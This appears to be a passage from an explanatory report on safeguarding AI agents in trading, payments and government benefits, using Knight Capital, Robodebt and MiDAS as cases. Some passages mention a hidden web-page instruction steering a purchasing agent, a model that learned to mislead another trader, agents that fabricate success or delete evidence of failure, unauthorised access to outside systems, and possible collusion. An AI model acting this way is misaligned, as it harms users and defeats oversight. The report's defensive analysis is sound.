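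Knight's Power Peg function had originally counted the shares traded and stopped when an order was complete. Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function. The server therefore kept sending small orders after the customers' orders had been filled. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

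Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven correctly updated servers, which activated Power Peg there too.

Knight had several controls, but none of them could stop the router. The account that collected the unexplained trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. If the $6.65 billion of unwanted positions had built up evenly, the account would have passed its limit in about a second. The main monitoring screen relied on people watching it, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight lost an average of $10 million a minute, so even if staff had stopped everything within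 five minutes, it would have lost about $50 million.

The SEC writes that a second technician's check could have averted the event. Such a check takes little effort and is worth having, but it guards against only one cause. Knight had made a similarly narrow fix before. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk kept using test data after a drill, and it fixed that system without considering whether other systems could send bad orders.

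Knight's review of its controls had the same weakness. Staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. If they had started from the possible loss, a ruinous position in unwanted shares, they would have had to ask what could block the router's orders.

### Checks before an order reaches the market

Knight had broken a rule that already existed. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5 in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). It applies to brokers that trade directly on US exchanges and similar venues, or that give customers access to them. According to the text in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker's controls must be reasonably designed to:

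- reject orders that would take a customer or the broker itself past a credit or capital limit set in advance;
- reject orders with an unreasonable price or size, whether singly or over a short period;
- reject orders that appear to be duplicates;
- restrict trading systems to people and accounts that the broker has approved;
- send surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades.

The capital limit has to include orders that have not traded yet. Suppose an agent may hold at most $1 million of shares. It owns $600,000 and has sent orders to buy another $300,000 when it asks to buy $200,000 more. If every order trades, it will own $1.1 million, so the broker should reject the last one. A program that counts only completed trades, as Knight's position limits did, would calculate a total of $800,000 and accept the order.

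The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of the financial controls. This matters for AI agents because a customer's agent may be able to change the customer's software but should not be able to change the broker's. The broker must also review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply. Knight's chief executive certified only that the firm had "processes" for complying.

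Like the dose limit at the water works, these checks apply whatever the reason for the request. But the rule does not set the size of the limits, and a limit of $10 billion would have done little to protect Knight. It also covers only trading through a broker, so it would not have stopped Lobstar Wilde from giving tokens away. Anyone who connects an agent to a market without a broker should add similar controls.

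### When sensible agents sell together

Limits on each agent do not prevent agents from causing harm together. Suppose ten agents hold equal amounts of a fund that tracks the whole stock market. To protect its owner, each agent sells everything once the price has fallen by a set amount, the first at 2%, the second at 3%, and so on up to 11%. Because there are few buyers, each sale lowers the price by another 1.2 percentage points.

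Bad news then lowers the price by 2%. The most cautious agent sells, which deepens the fall to 3.2%. That triggers the next agent, whose sale deepens it to 4.4%. Eventually all ten have sold, and the price is down 14%. If there were more buyers and each sale lowered the price by only 0.8 points, the fall would stop at 2.8% after one sale. Every agent follows a sensible rule and stays within its limits, but the size of the fall depends on how many others have similar rules and how many buyers are left.

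A market-wide circuit breaker pauses trading when prices fall too far. For most of the US trading day, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index stops trading for 15 minutes, as does a 13% fall. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. In the example, the fifth sale takes the fall to 8% and triggers the pause. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey, notes that a pause gives information time to spread and may prevent panic selling. Buyers can look for bargains, and firms can check what their agents are doing. If nobody does either, the sixth agent sells when trading resumes and the fall continues.

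Circuit breakers of this kind protect the market as a whole, not one firm. An index-based breaker would probably not have stopped Knight, which was buying about as much as it was selling. Most crypto tokens have no such breaker.

The danger is greater if agents make similar decisions. Statisticians measure similarity with a correlation, *ρ*, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. If the errors of *n* agents all have the same correlation with each other, averaging them removes only as much error as averaging this number of independent agents:

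**n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)**

With a correlation of 0.5, ten agents count as 1.8 independent ones and a hundred count as just under 2. An investor who spreads money across a hundred similar agents therefore still carries most of the risk of a shared mistake.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) compared the trading decisions of seven language models in 64 scenarios that varied a share's underlying value, recent price movements and analysts' views. The researchers removed the part of each decision that the gap between price and underlying value could explain, because traders who respond to that gap push prices back towards the underlying value. The remaining parts were more alike among the more capable models. Coming from the same company made no significant difference to how alike two models were, so using several suppliers may not give much protection. However, the study covered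 only seven models, and they responded to set scenarios rather than trading in a real market.

Hansen and Lee (2025) report more reassuring results in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. They repeated classic experiments on herding, in which people copy each other's investments, and found that AI agents relied mostly on their own information and herded less than people do, though instructions to maximise profit could induce them to herd. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) compares this result with a study in which models copied the analysts' ratings they were shown, and notes that nobody has tested which behaviour dominates in live markets.

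The findings are compatible because traders can end up on the same side without copying each other. Two agents that ignore each other can still sell at the same moment if they use similar models to read the same news. Hansen and Lee's results are good evidence against copying but provide little evidence about whether similar models lead agents to make the same trades.

### An old risk or a new one

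One view is that these risks differ little from those of earlier algorithmic trading. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026), a paper about AI agents that advise investors, names three precedents. In 1987, many investors used portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling as prices fell, which added to that year's crash. In 2007, funds with similar mathematical strategies sold at the same time. In the Flash Crash of 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. None of these events involved a language model. On this view, regulators mostly need to enforce existing controls.

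This is largely right for errors within one firm. Rule 15c3-5 would apply to an AI agent that repeated Knight's mistake just as it applied to Knight's server. The argument is weaker when many agents behave the same way, for three reasons.

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* examines a situation that could soon arise, in which millions of households take advice from agents built on the same few models. Those agents might act more alike than the funds of 2007, which wrote their own programs.

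Agents that read text also create a new way to manipulate a market. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a simulation in which a trading program controlled a language model that posted on an artificial social network. The program learned to mislead a trader that followed public mood, and its own profit rose by about 50%.

Nobody can list in advance the news that would lead a language model to sell, whereas a firm can work out from a conventional program's rules when the program will sell. Regulators therefore have to learn from experiments what leads a language model to sell.

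### The Bank of England's work on agents

The Bank of England has begun such experiments. In April 2026 it told a parliamentary committee that it would test AI agents for herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The tests are part of BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), in which the Bank, the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank study language models acting as portfolio managers in a simulated market.

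Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, told a central banking conference in June that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly (Breeden 2026, *Agents of change*). Agents that respond to the same triggers in the same way could worsen price swings in a crisis. Regulators therefore have to ask whether the financial system can "observe and contain" agents' behaviour, as well as whether each firm uses its models well.

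Breeden suggested exploring whether agents' goals could include the public interest and whether markets need guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse. In the same speech, Breeden doubted that a human could realistically approve every action. The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch in September, according to *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026). The design of such a switch matters because stopping every agent would also stop any that were about to buy.

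Firms are already giving agents some authority. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports an October survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, another UK regulator. Among the financial firms that completed the full survey, 80% used agents to support human decisions, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Firms could be in more than one group. The figures do not count agents that trade or move money separately.

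In November the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee judged that AI agents still had only a limited role in the functions on which the financial system depends. It wanted safeguards to grow along with the agents' authority. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) adds that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them. Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that committee member Jonathan Hall also warned that trading agents could collude.

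The committee is also concerned about bank deposits. Suppose 100,000 customers of a bank each let an agent move £20,000 to whichever bank pays the most interest. If a rival raises its rate one evening, £2 billion could leave overnight, and a bank that has lent out most of its deposits may not have that much in cash. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in November that agents could move deposits faster than banks can respond (EconoTimes, *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*, 2026). A random delay, like the one for the car chargers, would spread the withdrawals over several days, but keeping customers from their own money is a much more serious imposition than charging a car half an hour later.

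### Giving an agent authority to spend

A customer who gives an agent a card number and security code lets it spend up to the card's limit anywhere. Payment companies have been developing narrower permissions. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses "mandates", which are digitally signed statements of what the customer allows. If anyone changes the amount or the product afterwards, the signature no longer matches. The payments company Stripe introduced a token that works for only one seller, up to a set amount and until a set time.

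Suppose a customer signs a mandate that lets an agent spend up to £600 on a return flight to Madrid from 3 to 6 March. The seller or the customer's bank can reject a £700 ticket without trusting the agent. The same check would block the purchase if a hidden instruction on a web page led the agent to try to buy gift cards. But an attacker could still steer the agent to a £590 ticket when the same flight costs £200 elsewhere, because that purchase is within the mandate.

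Limits become harder to enforce when one mandate covers several purchases. If a customer allows £100 for groceries and ten shops each check only that their own bill is no more than £100, the agent can spend £1,000. One party, most naturally the customer's bank, has to track the remaining allowance and subtract each purchase before approving the next. Breeden named consent for multiple transactions as one of the main issues for regulators and industry standards.

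According to Business Quarter, financial institutions will also have to establish which system started a transaction, which customer it represented and what authority it had. An agent's signature can identify the system. Visa's 2025 Trusted Agent Protocol uses signed requests to help shops tell approved agents from other automated visitors. An approved agent can still make mistakes, so identity checks mainly help people trace an error afterwards. Some institutions have gone further and restricted outside agents' access to customers' accounts.

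Liability is the least settled part. If the agent books a flight for 13 March, the signed mandate shows that the customer never agreed to it, which gives them a good case for a refund but doesn't establish whether the agent's developer, the seller or the bank should pay. If the agent books a flight on the right day that leaves at 5 a.m., the customer did authorise it. Breeden noted in June that the UK Treasury planned to consult on how payment rules should adapt to agents, and in November the Financial Policy Committee still regarded accountability, liability and compensation as unresolved. Until the rules are clearer, a customer should assume that money spent within the mandate may be impossible to recover, and set the mandate's spending limit at an amount they can afford to lose.

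## Benefits, taxes and official records: preventing wrongful decisions at scale

An AI agent in a government office can cost someone money just by changing a record, because other people and programs rely on that record to make decisions. A wrong entry can lead to a debt notice, a stopped benefit, a refused licence or a fraud flag.

### How an entry becomes an act

Suppose an AI agent at a benefits office compares claims with tax records and writes "overpaid by $3,000, possible fraud" in a claimant's file. A collection program reads the entry and sends a demand. If the claimant does not pay, the tax office withholds a refund and the claimant's employer has to deduct money from their wages. A lender finds the debt in a credit check and refuses a loan, and a licensing office rejects the claimant's application to drive a taxi.

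None of these organisations examines the original claim. The lender has never seen the claimant's payslips, and the employer has to obey the order. The doubt is also lost, because the collection program has a field for the amount but no way to mark it as "possible".

If the benefits office later deletes the entry, the copies remain. The office can refund the $3,000, but by then the claimant may have sold a car to pay it and lost a job that required driving.

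### Ten thousand errors and 200 reviews a week

Suppose the agent decides one million cases and gets 99% of them right.

**1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10,000 wrongful decisions**

**10,000 ÷ 200 reviews a week = 50 weeks**

Even if every affected person appeals, a review office that clears 200 cases a week needs about a year to review the wrongful decisions, and longer if people with correct decisions appeal too.

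Software that decides a million cases with a 1% error rate makes 10,000 mistakes, and it can issue all those decisions in one night. Five hundred clerks who each decided 2,000 cases a year at the same error rate would make as many mistakes, but at about 192 a week, which the review office could just handle. Software errors can also be concentrated in one group, because a faulty rule repeats the same mistake for the same kind of person, while the clerks' mistakes would vary. If all 10,000 errors fall on the 5% of claimants with irregular wages, the error rate for that group is 20%.

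### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme and Michigan's MiDAS system were earlier forms of automation that used fixed rules rather than AI agents. Both are unusually well documented because courts and official inquiries examined them for years.

Robodebt ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the scheme took a person's income from tax records, divided it evenly into fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported at the time. If the person could not explain a difference, the government recorded a debt.

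This rule works only for people with steady incomes. Suppose a shop worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. The tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The worker therefore appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned, the false debt is 13 × A$500 = A$6,500.

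Robodebt also shifted the burden of proof onto recipients. In earlier checks, officers examined the file and could require information from employers, according to text from the Royal Commission's report that Self-Employed Australia reposted. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the figure themselves or face a debt and possibly an automatic 10% penalty. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that the letters had no phone number for some periods and did not explain how or why the debt had arisen. At the 2017 peak, the government sent 20,000 notices a week, according to *Robodebt*, a page published by the Australian Greens, a political party. The review office in the example above would need 100 weeks to check one week's notices.

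The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It later admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts that rested on averaging alone. Those debts were invalid, but some of the people may still have owed money, and the court gives no figure for how many owed nothing.

Feedback about the error was available throughout. A tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging, and the government had legal advice that the practice was unlawful. Each tribunal decision settled one person's debt, while the rule kept producing others. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the judge saw little evidence that ministers or officials actually knew the system was unlawful. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, later uncovered new evidence, so the 2026 settlement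 also covers a claim of misfeasance in public office, a serious abuse of official power. Safeguards for such systems can't depend on officials' willingness to find their own mistakes.

The government cancelled the averaged debts, promised refunds and agreed in 2020 to pay a further A$112 million. The court approved that settlement in 2021. According to Garbutt-Young in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, the 2026 settlement adds A$475 million in compensation, which about 125,000 registered claimants will share. The average payment will be at most A$3,800. Distributing the compensation may cost up to another A$60 million.

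The New Daily (2026) reports that the scheme cost the government more than A$2.4 billion. That figure matches the sum of the cancelled debts and the settlements, so it seems to include money the government had no right to. Money could not repair the worst harm. The judge in 2026 referred to many documented deaths connected to Robodebt claims, and the settlement includes people who developed a psychiatric illness after such a death.

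### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency let MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, decide fraud cases from October 2013 to August 2015. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* sets out the steps:

1. MiDAS flagged a difference between a claimant's statements and an employer's records, and sent the claimant a questionnaire.
2. If the claimant did not answer within 10 days online or 14 days on paper, MiDAS recorded deliberate fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if the claimant denied any intent to deceive.
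3. MiDAS demanded the money back with a penalty of two to four times the amount.
4. If the claimant neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, the state intercepted tax refunds and then took money from wages.

MiDAS could not distinguish lies from mistakes. When an employer did not list pay by week, MiDAS also divided the quarter's pay equally over 13 weeks, according to a related ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan.

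Patti Jo Cahoo stopped claiming benefits in June 2013. The questionnaire arrived in her online account in May 2014, and she did not answer it. She later admitted deleting the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming. The system treated her failure to answer as proof of fraud, although it was evidence that she had stopped reading the messages. A year after the questionnaire arrived, the agency demanded $7,095 and a penalty of $28,380.

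Responding to the agency did not guarantee protection either. Grant Bauserman appealed on time against a demand for $19,910. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), the agency took his tax refund about six months after its demand, while the dispute was still open. Three months later, the agency declared its findings "null and void" and returned the money.

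Published error rates for MiDAS differ because they cover different cases.

| Evidence | Fraud findings that did not stand | Which cases it covers |
|---|---|---|
| First state review, 2016 | 93% | Only some of the findings |
| Full state review, 2017: decided by computer | 85% of 40,195 | Cases that nobody had appealed |
| Full state review, 2017: computer flag, then staff | 44% of 22,589 | Cases that nobody had appealed |
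| Hearings before judges, from the state audit | 92% | Only cases that reached a judge |

The first figure comes from Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The last, which includes findings that judges changed or sent back, comes from FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016). Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* applies the 93% to more than 60,000 findings. The rate in the full review was lower but still very bad. The review overturned 43,928 of 62,784 findings, or 70%, according to the Small Business Association of Michigan.

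Most of the people cleared in the full review had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). Others had done nothing wrong. In an earlier batch of cases handled by staff, 72% of the reversals came from averaged wages (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). Another cause was a data import fault that left the system without all the information it needed, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*.

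Only 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total, went through appeals. If 7% of the 10,000 people in the earlier example appealed, the review office would clear their cases in three and a half weeks, and managers would see a short queue while 9,300 wrong decisions stood. Even with so few fraud appeals, Michigan's overall backlog passed 26,000 cases in April 2015. The state's penalty and interest fund grew from $3 million to more than $69 million in about a year, according to Kohl, so an office that judged the system by the money it brought in would have considered it a success.

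The agency set aside more than $20.8 million for refunds. Bridge Michigan reports that the state also paid $20 million in 2022 to settle a class action. The same year, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that people can claim damages if the state takes their property without a fair hearing.

Corrections still missed some people. Kohl writes that the agency treats findings as final after 30 days, even if the notice went to an old address, and that it was still taking wages from some claimants years later. Others lost their homes or kept failing credit checks. The agency reconsidered Kristen Mendyk's case, but she had moved, and the post office returned its letter as undeliverable.

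### What carries over to AI agents

The judge in *Cahoo* called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It was dangerous because of its authority and a rule that treated people who did not respond as guilty. An AI agent with the same authority and rule could do the same damage, however well it reads documents.

A good agent could avoid the averaging mistake by noticing that a job ended in December and asking the employer for weekly figures. It could also write to the claimant in plain language. Robodebt could do none of this. Its rules stayed in place until a person changed them, and the Royal Commission called it "extremely rigid", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

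Rigid rules have the advantage that their errors are easier to find. Once officials accepted that averaging was wrong, they could find and cancel every debt that relied on it. A language model may misread one payslip and read the next correctly, so no search will find all its errors. The office therefore has to keep the documents the agent used and the model version for every decision. Without these records, it may have to decide every case again to correct the errors.

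A language model can also write a clear, confident explanation for a wrong decision, and some people who should appeal will believe it. Robodebt's letters explained little, which at least gave recipients a reason to be suspicious.

### Agents in public offices in 2026

The best-documented government uses of AI still leave decisions about individuals to staff. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026), a report from a conference of US officials, describes two State Department tools. One is a chatbot, StateChat, which the department estimates saves staff about two hours a week, and the other monitors the media. Both tools inform staff but do not decide cases. *HHS plans AI pilot for employees who need more than chatbots* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the US health department was planning a pilot to learn how employees use more advanced AI and what wider use would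 require.

AI also has a growing role in writing US regulations. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports concern that it could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend. A regulation affects far more people than one benefit decision, so even a drafting tool can have wide effects if officials do not check its output.

Private firms appear to have given agents more authority, based on the UK survey of financial firms described in the previous section. However, the survey covers all kinds of agents, not only those that decide on loans or claims.

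Pressure to go further comes partly from staff cuts. Rudolf Rojas, an IT and security manager at the US Department of Agriculture, told the conference that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because the department no longer had the resources. He wants agents to do the work with minimal privileges and report back, but only where the agency manages risk well and its networks are well protected and monitored. These conditions are sensible for keeping intruders out, but they would not help a claimant whose payslip the agent has misread.

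Rojas is right about the workload if a person has to review every case. One million cases at six minutes each take 100,000 hours, a year's work for about 60 full-time reviewers. If an agent may approve claims alone and a person reviews only the 50,000 refusals, for half an hour each, the office needs about 15 reviewers.

### Legal limits on solely automated decisions

After MiDAS, Michigan banned by law fraud findings based solely on computer-identified discrepancies. Kohl adds that the US Department of Labor has issued guidance against automatic determinations without human review. The EU's 2016 General Data Protection Regulation set a broader limit by giving people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The EU's AI Act adds separate duties for systems it classes as high-risk.

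Australia's Robodebt Royal Commission found that removing the human element was a key factor in the harm, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. The commission also recommended telling people when a decision about them is automated and how to challenge it. The government agreed to create a legal framework for automation and to give a public body the power to audit automated decisions, according to UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response*. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individual rights better than they address the structural causes of such schemes.

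The word "solely" is the weak point in many of these laws. In *Cahoo*, two contractors argued that the claimants could not sue because staff had taken part in their cases. The court disagreed because staff had applied the same decision rules as the computer. A person who follows the same faulty rule is not an independent safeguard. The 44% reversal rate for staff-handled cases supports this.

A label can also misidentify who made a decision. An agency witness concluded that an examiner had made the findings against Mendyk, but each step was marked "batch" in the system's log, the term for an automatic change. The steps had also followed one another within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

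One of the contractors had recommended that examiners review every decision MiDAS proposed, but the agency did not adopt the plan. Under it, only examiners who disagreed with the computer would have needed a manager's approval, which would have strengthened automation bias by making it quicker to agree. In a genuine review, a person reads the evidence before seeing the agent's conclusion and can reject that conclusion without extra work. A log should record which documents the reviewer opened and for how long.

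### Five constraints for an agent that affects people's rights

As at the water works, each constraint needs something outside the agent to enforce it.

1. **No adverse effect before notice and a chance to reply.** The payment system refuses to stop a benefit or collect a debt until the office has evidence that the notice arrived, the reply period has passed and someone has considered any reply. If nobody answers, staff try another route, such as a phone call.
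2. **Every reason cites evidence.** A program rejects any decision that lacks a document for each disputed week. It would have blocked every debt that rested only on averages.
3. **Batches stay within the capacity to review them.** The system that sends the notices enforces a weekly limit.
4. **Staff audit a sample before release.** Nothing in the batch takes effect until the sample passes.
5. **Corrections follow the record.** The office logs everyone who receives an entry, sends each of them the correction and asks for confirmation.

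US law already applies the first constraint to some collections. Before a state can take a federal tax refund for an unemployment debt, it must notify the debtor, allow 60 days for evidence and consider any evidence it receives. The claimants in *Bauserman* alleged that MiDAS allowed no such period. The constraint needs an exception for urgent cases, such as when a thief has just redirected someone's benefit to a new bank account. The office can hold that payment for a few days while it phones the claimant.

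The limit on batches follows from the appeals calculation:

**largest weekly batch = reviews per week ÷ share of decisions that need review**

An office that can review 200 decisions a week can issue 20,000 a week if 1% of them need review. If 85% need review, as in the cases that MiDAS decided by itself, the office can issue only 235. A new system's error rate is unknown, so the first batch should contain no more than 200 decisions so that the office can review them all.

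An audit can estimate the error rate before anyone is harmed. A random sample of 20 of MiDAS's automatic findings would have contained about 17 that could not be upheld. Detecting lower error rates requires larger samples. If 1% of decisions are wrong, a sample of 20 will contain no errors 82% of the time, but a sample of 300 will contain none only 5% of the time. Auditors have to compare decisions with payslips or other original evidence, because a check against the same averaged income would pass every decision. They should also sample people with irregular wages separately, since a low overall error rate can hide a high one in a small group.

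### The harm from delay and human decisions

The main argument against these constraints is that slow, manual systems also hurt people. If a benefit is worth $350 a week and staff take ten weeks to approve it, a household with no other income is $3,500 short even if the decision is correct.

Michigan's history supports the argument that people make many errors. During the recession before MiDAS, its unemployment office failed to catch overpayments and fraud that cost an estimated $260 million, according to Michigan Public (2011). In the year to September 2016, when only trained staff decided fraud cases, judges reversed or changed 41% of the agency decisions they reviewed, including those unrelated to fraud. The error rate across all decisions was probably lower, because people are more likely to appeal decisions that look wrong and hearings often bring out new facts.

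Removing automatic checks can be expensive too. During the pandemic, Michigan paid $39 billion in unemployment benefits through an overwhelmed system whose fraud controls the agency had removed. Auditors found that at least $3.9 billion was improper, according to Bridge Michigan. These audits measure the state's losses but not what happened to people who waited too long for a payment, so they probably understate the benefit of paying quickly.

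The evidence supports using automation to approve claims quickly and to find suspicious ones, while keeping the slower procedure for decisions that take something away. But an approval can still hurt the claimant if the office later reverses it. FOX 17 reports that MiDAS approved and paid benefits, then reversed the approvals and demanded the money back with penalties. An office that lets an agent approve claims should therefore treat the agent's mistakes as its own. It can stop future payments after giving notice, but it should not penalize someone who answered its questions honestly. It may also have to write off money the person has already spent on rent.

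## Detecting failure, stopping and recovering

Some harmful actions will get past every limit on the agent. People or software then have to notice the failure, diagnose it, intervene and bring the system to a safe state before the hazard causes a loss. Restoring what the agent changed and learning from the failure can take much longer.

### The time available

A response works only if it is faster than the hazard:

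**time to detect + time to decide + time to stop < time until the hazard becomes a loss**

Engineers call the time on the right the process safety time. The standard definition, which EEMUA's *Process Safety Time* quotes, starts the clock when something fails. Operators can't respond until they know about the failure, so Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, start theirs at the alarm:

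**(dangerous value − alarm setting) ÷ rate of change**

In the first tank example, the water overflows 50 minutes after the sensor sticks. Suppose a separate gauge sounds an alarm at 4 metres. The water has 1 metre left to rise at 5 centimetres a minute, so the operator has 20 minutes before it overflows. Akintoye and Harrow cite an industry guideline that people need at least 20 to 30 minutes to respond to a safety alarm. Lowering the alarm to 3.5 metres would give the operator 30 minutes.

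Akintoye and Harrow also simulated three failures at a distillation column, including a blocked outlet that raised the pressure. In all three, the time between alarm and danger was well below the guideline's minimum, so they concluded that the alarms could not count as protection layers. An automatic system has to handle such failures. *Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022) describes a common rule of thumb that the system should respond in less than half the process safety time.

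The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so even a one-minute reaction would have been too slow. The hosting company has since added a 48-hour delay. With that delay, the founder, who reacted in ten minutes, would have had more than 47 hours to cancel the deletion.

Slow hazards can also cause harm before the response is complete. Suppose an agent wrongly stops benefits for households that have enough savings to pay eight weeks' rent. The office audits decisions every four weeks, then takes two weeks to find the cause, one to approve a correction and two to restart the payments. In the worst case, this takes nine weeks, and the first households miss their rent. A weekly audit would cut the total to six weeks. Suspending the agent would protect other claimants, but these households are safe only when their money arrives, so the response time has to include the time to restore payments.

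Detection delays in real incidents vary just as widely. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive data for two hours before anyone noticed. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems, one of which had gone undetected for months.

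Some slow failures are invisible to any single organisation. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June record a discussion among people from finance, technology and academia about how AI errors might spread between firms. An outage at a shared supplier could cause trouble within minutes, but similar errors at many firms could build up gradually and go unnoticed until someone compares the firms.

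### Errors that look like success

Conventional failure detectors are designed for programs that either work or crash, but *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) argues that agents can fail in other ways. An agent's plan can fail while every tool reports success, and some agents have invented successful results or deleted evidence of failure.

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested whether agents notice when their tools go wrong. Six models attempted 24 tasks involving travel bookings, trading, file management and similar software. In most runs, Kraishan's program introduced one fault. Some faults produced an error message, such as a timeout. Others made the tool return a plausible but wrong value, such as a number off by 20 to 60%.

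The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of the runs with an error message but in only 58.8% of the runs with a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of the runs without an injected fault, partly because the test software produced some errors of its own. The 58.8% figure therefore probably overstates how often they spotted the wrong value.

An instruction to check every result made no measurable difference. Models that reason at length before acting noticed fewer faults than simpler models from the same families, although they changed their plans more often. Kraishan used small or older models, and newer ones may do better, but an agent's own report is still an unreliable way to detect failure. A company can detect failures more reliably by using a source that the agent does not control. For example, a supplier can confirm that a payment arrived, and a second analyser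 can check the chlorine in the water.

### Matching the monitoring to the agent

Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, set out a way to decide how much monitoring an agent needs in September 2025. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that follows an agent's behaviour as it happens, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or alerts a person. The need for it depends on three factors:

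| Factor | Calls for more monitoring | Calls for less |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Handling sensitive data, changing critical systems, affecting someone's health | Scheduling, summarising |
| Reversibility | Sending money or messages, deleting data | Working in a test environment |
| Affordances (what the agent's design lets it do and reach) | Choosing and combining tools freely, remembering earlier sessions | Using fixed tools in a fixed order |

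Partnership on AI recommends checks before an action, during it and across several steps, because no single check catches everything. The speed of a failure helps determine which check to use. If a deletion takes nine seconds, only a check beforehand can prevent the loss. Checks across steps suit slow failures, such as a long series of small payments to a fraudster.

The evidence for this approach is mostly indirect. Partnership on AI argues from the experience of safety-critical industries that detecting failures can reduce harm. Chemical plants offer some support, but they also show what detection depends on. Akintoye and Harrow's alarms left too little time to act, and the alarms at Buncefield all relied on one gauge that stuck. A dangerous temperature in a plant is also easier to define than a dangerous email sent by an AI system.

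Anthropic's test of its coding agent, described earlier, provides more direct support. An automatic check caught far more of the planted dangerous commands than human testers did. But the test covered only software, and only checks made before an action, so it provides no evidence about monitoring that has to recognise a failure halfway through a task. Partnership on AI itself calls for more research on how to design and evaluate failure detection.

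Cost also limits monitoring. Srikumar, who leads Partnership on AI's safety programme, and Nguyen write that mature monitoring for large numbers of agents does not exist yet. Recording every step would be too expensive for a bank that takes on thousands of new clients a day, and the records are often split between companies that do not share them. They recommend monitoring risky agents heavily and others lightly. Anthropic did something similar when filtering its models' answers, running a simple check on everything and a more computationally intensive one only on what the first check flagged. This cut the extra computation from 23% to about 1%.

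Srikumar and Nguyen also answer the objection that companies should restrict agents instead of monitoring them. They argue that restrictions work only if someone can predict the failures. The chlorine cap doesn't need such a prediction, but no cap covers a loss that nobody has listed, and monitoring may give the first warning of that loss.

### One real alarm in a hundred

Suppose 1 in every 10,000 of an agent's actions is harmful. A detector catches 99% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Over a million actions, it produces these alarms:

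| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Alarms | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |

**99 ÷ 10,098 = 0.98%**

About 1 alarm in 100 is real, even though the detector is right 99% of the time. Harmless actions are so common that the 1% it wrongly flags far outnumber the harmful ones.

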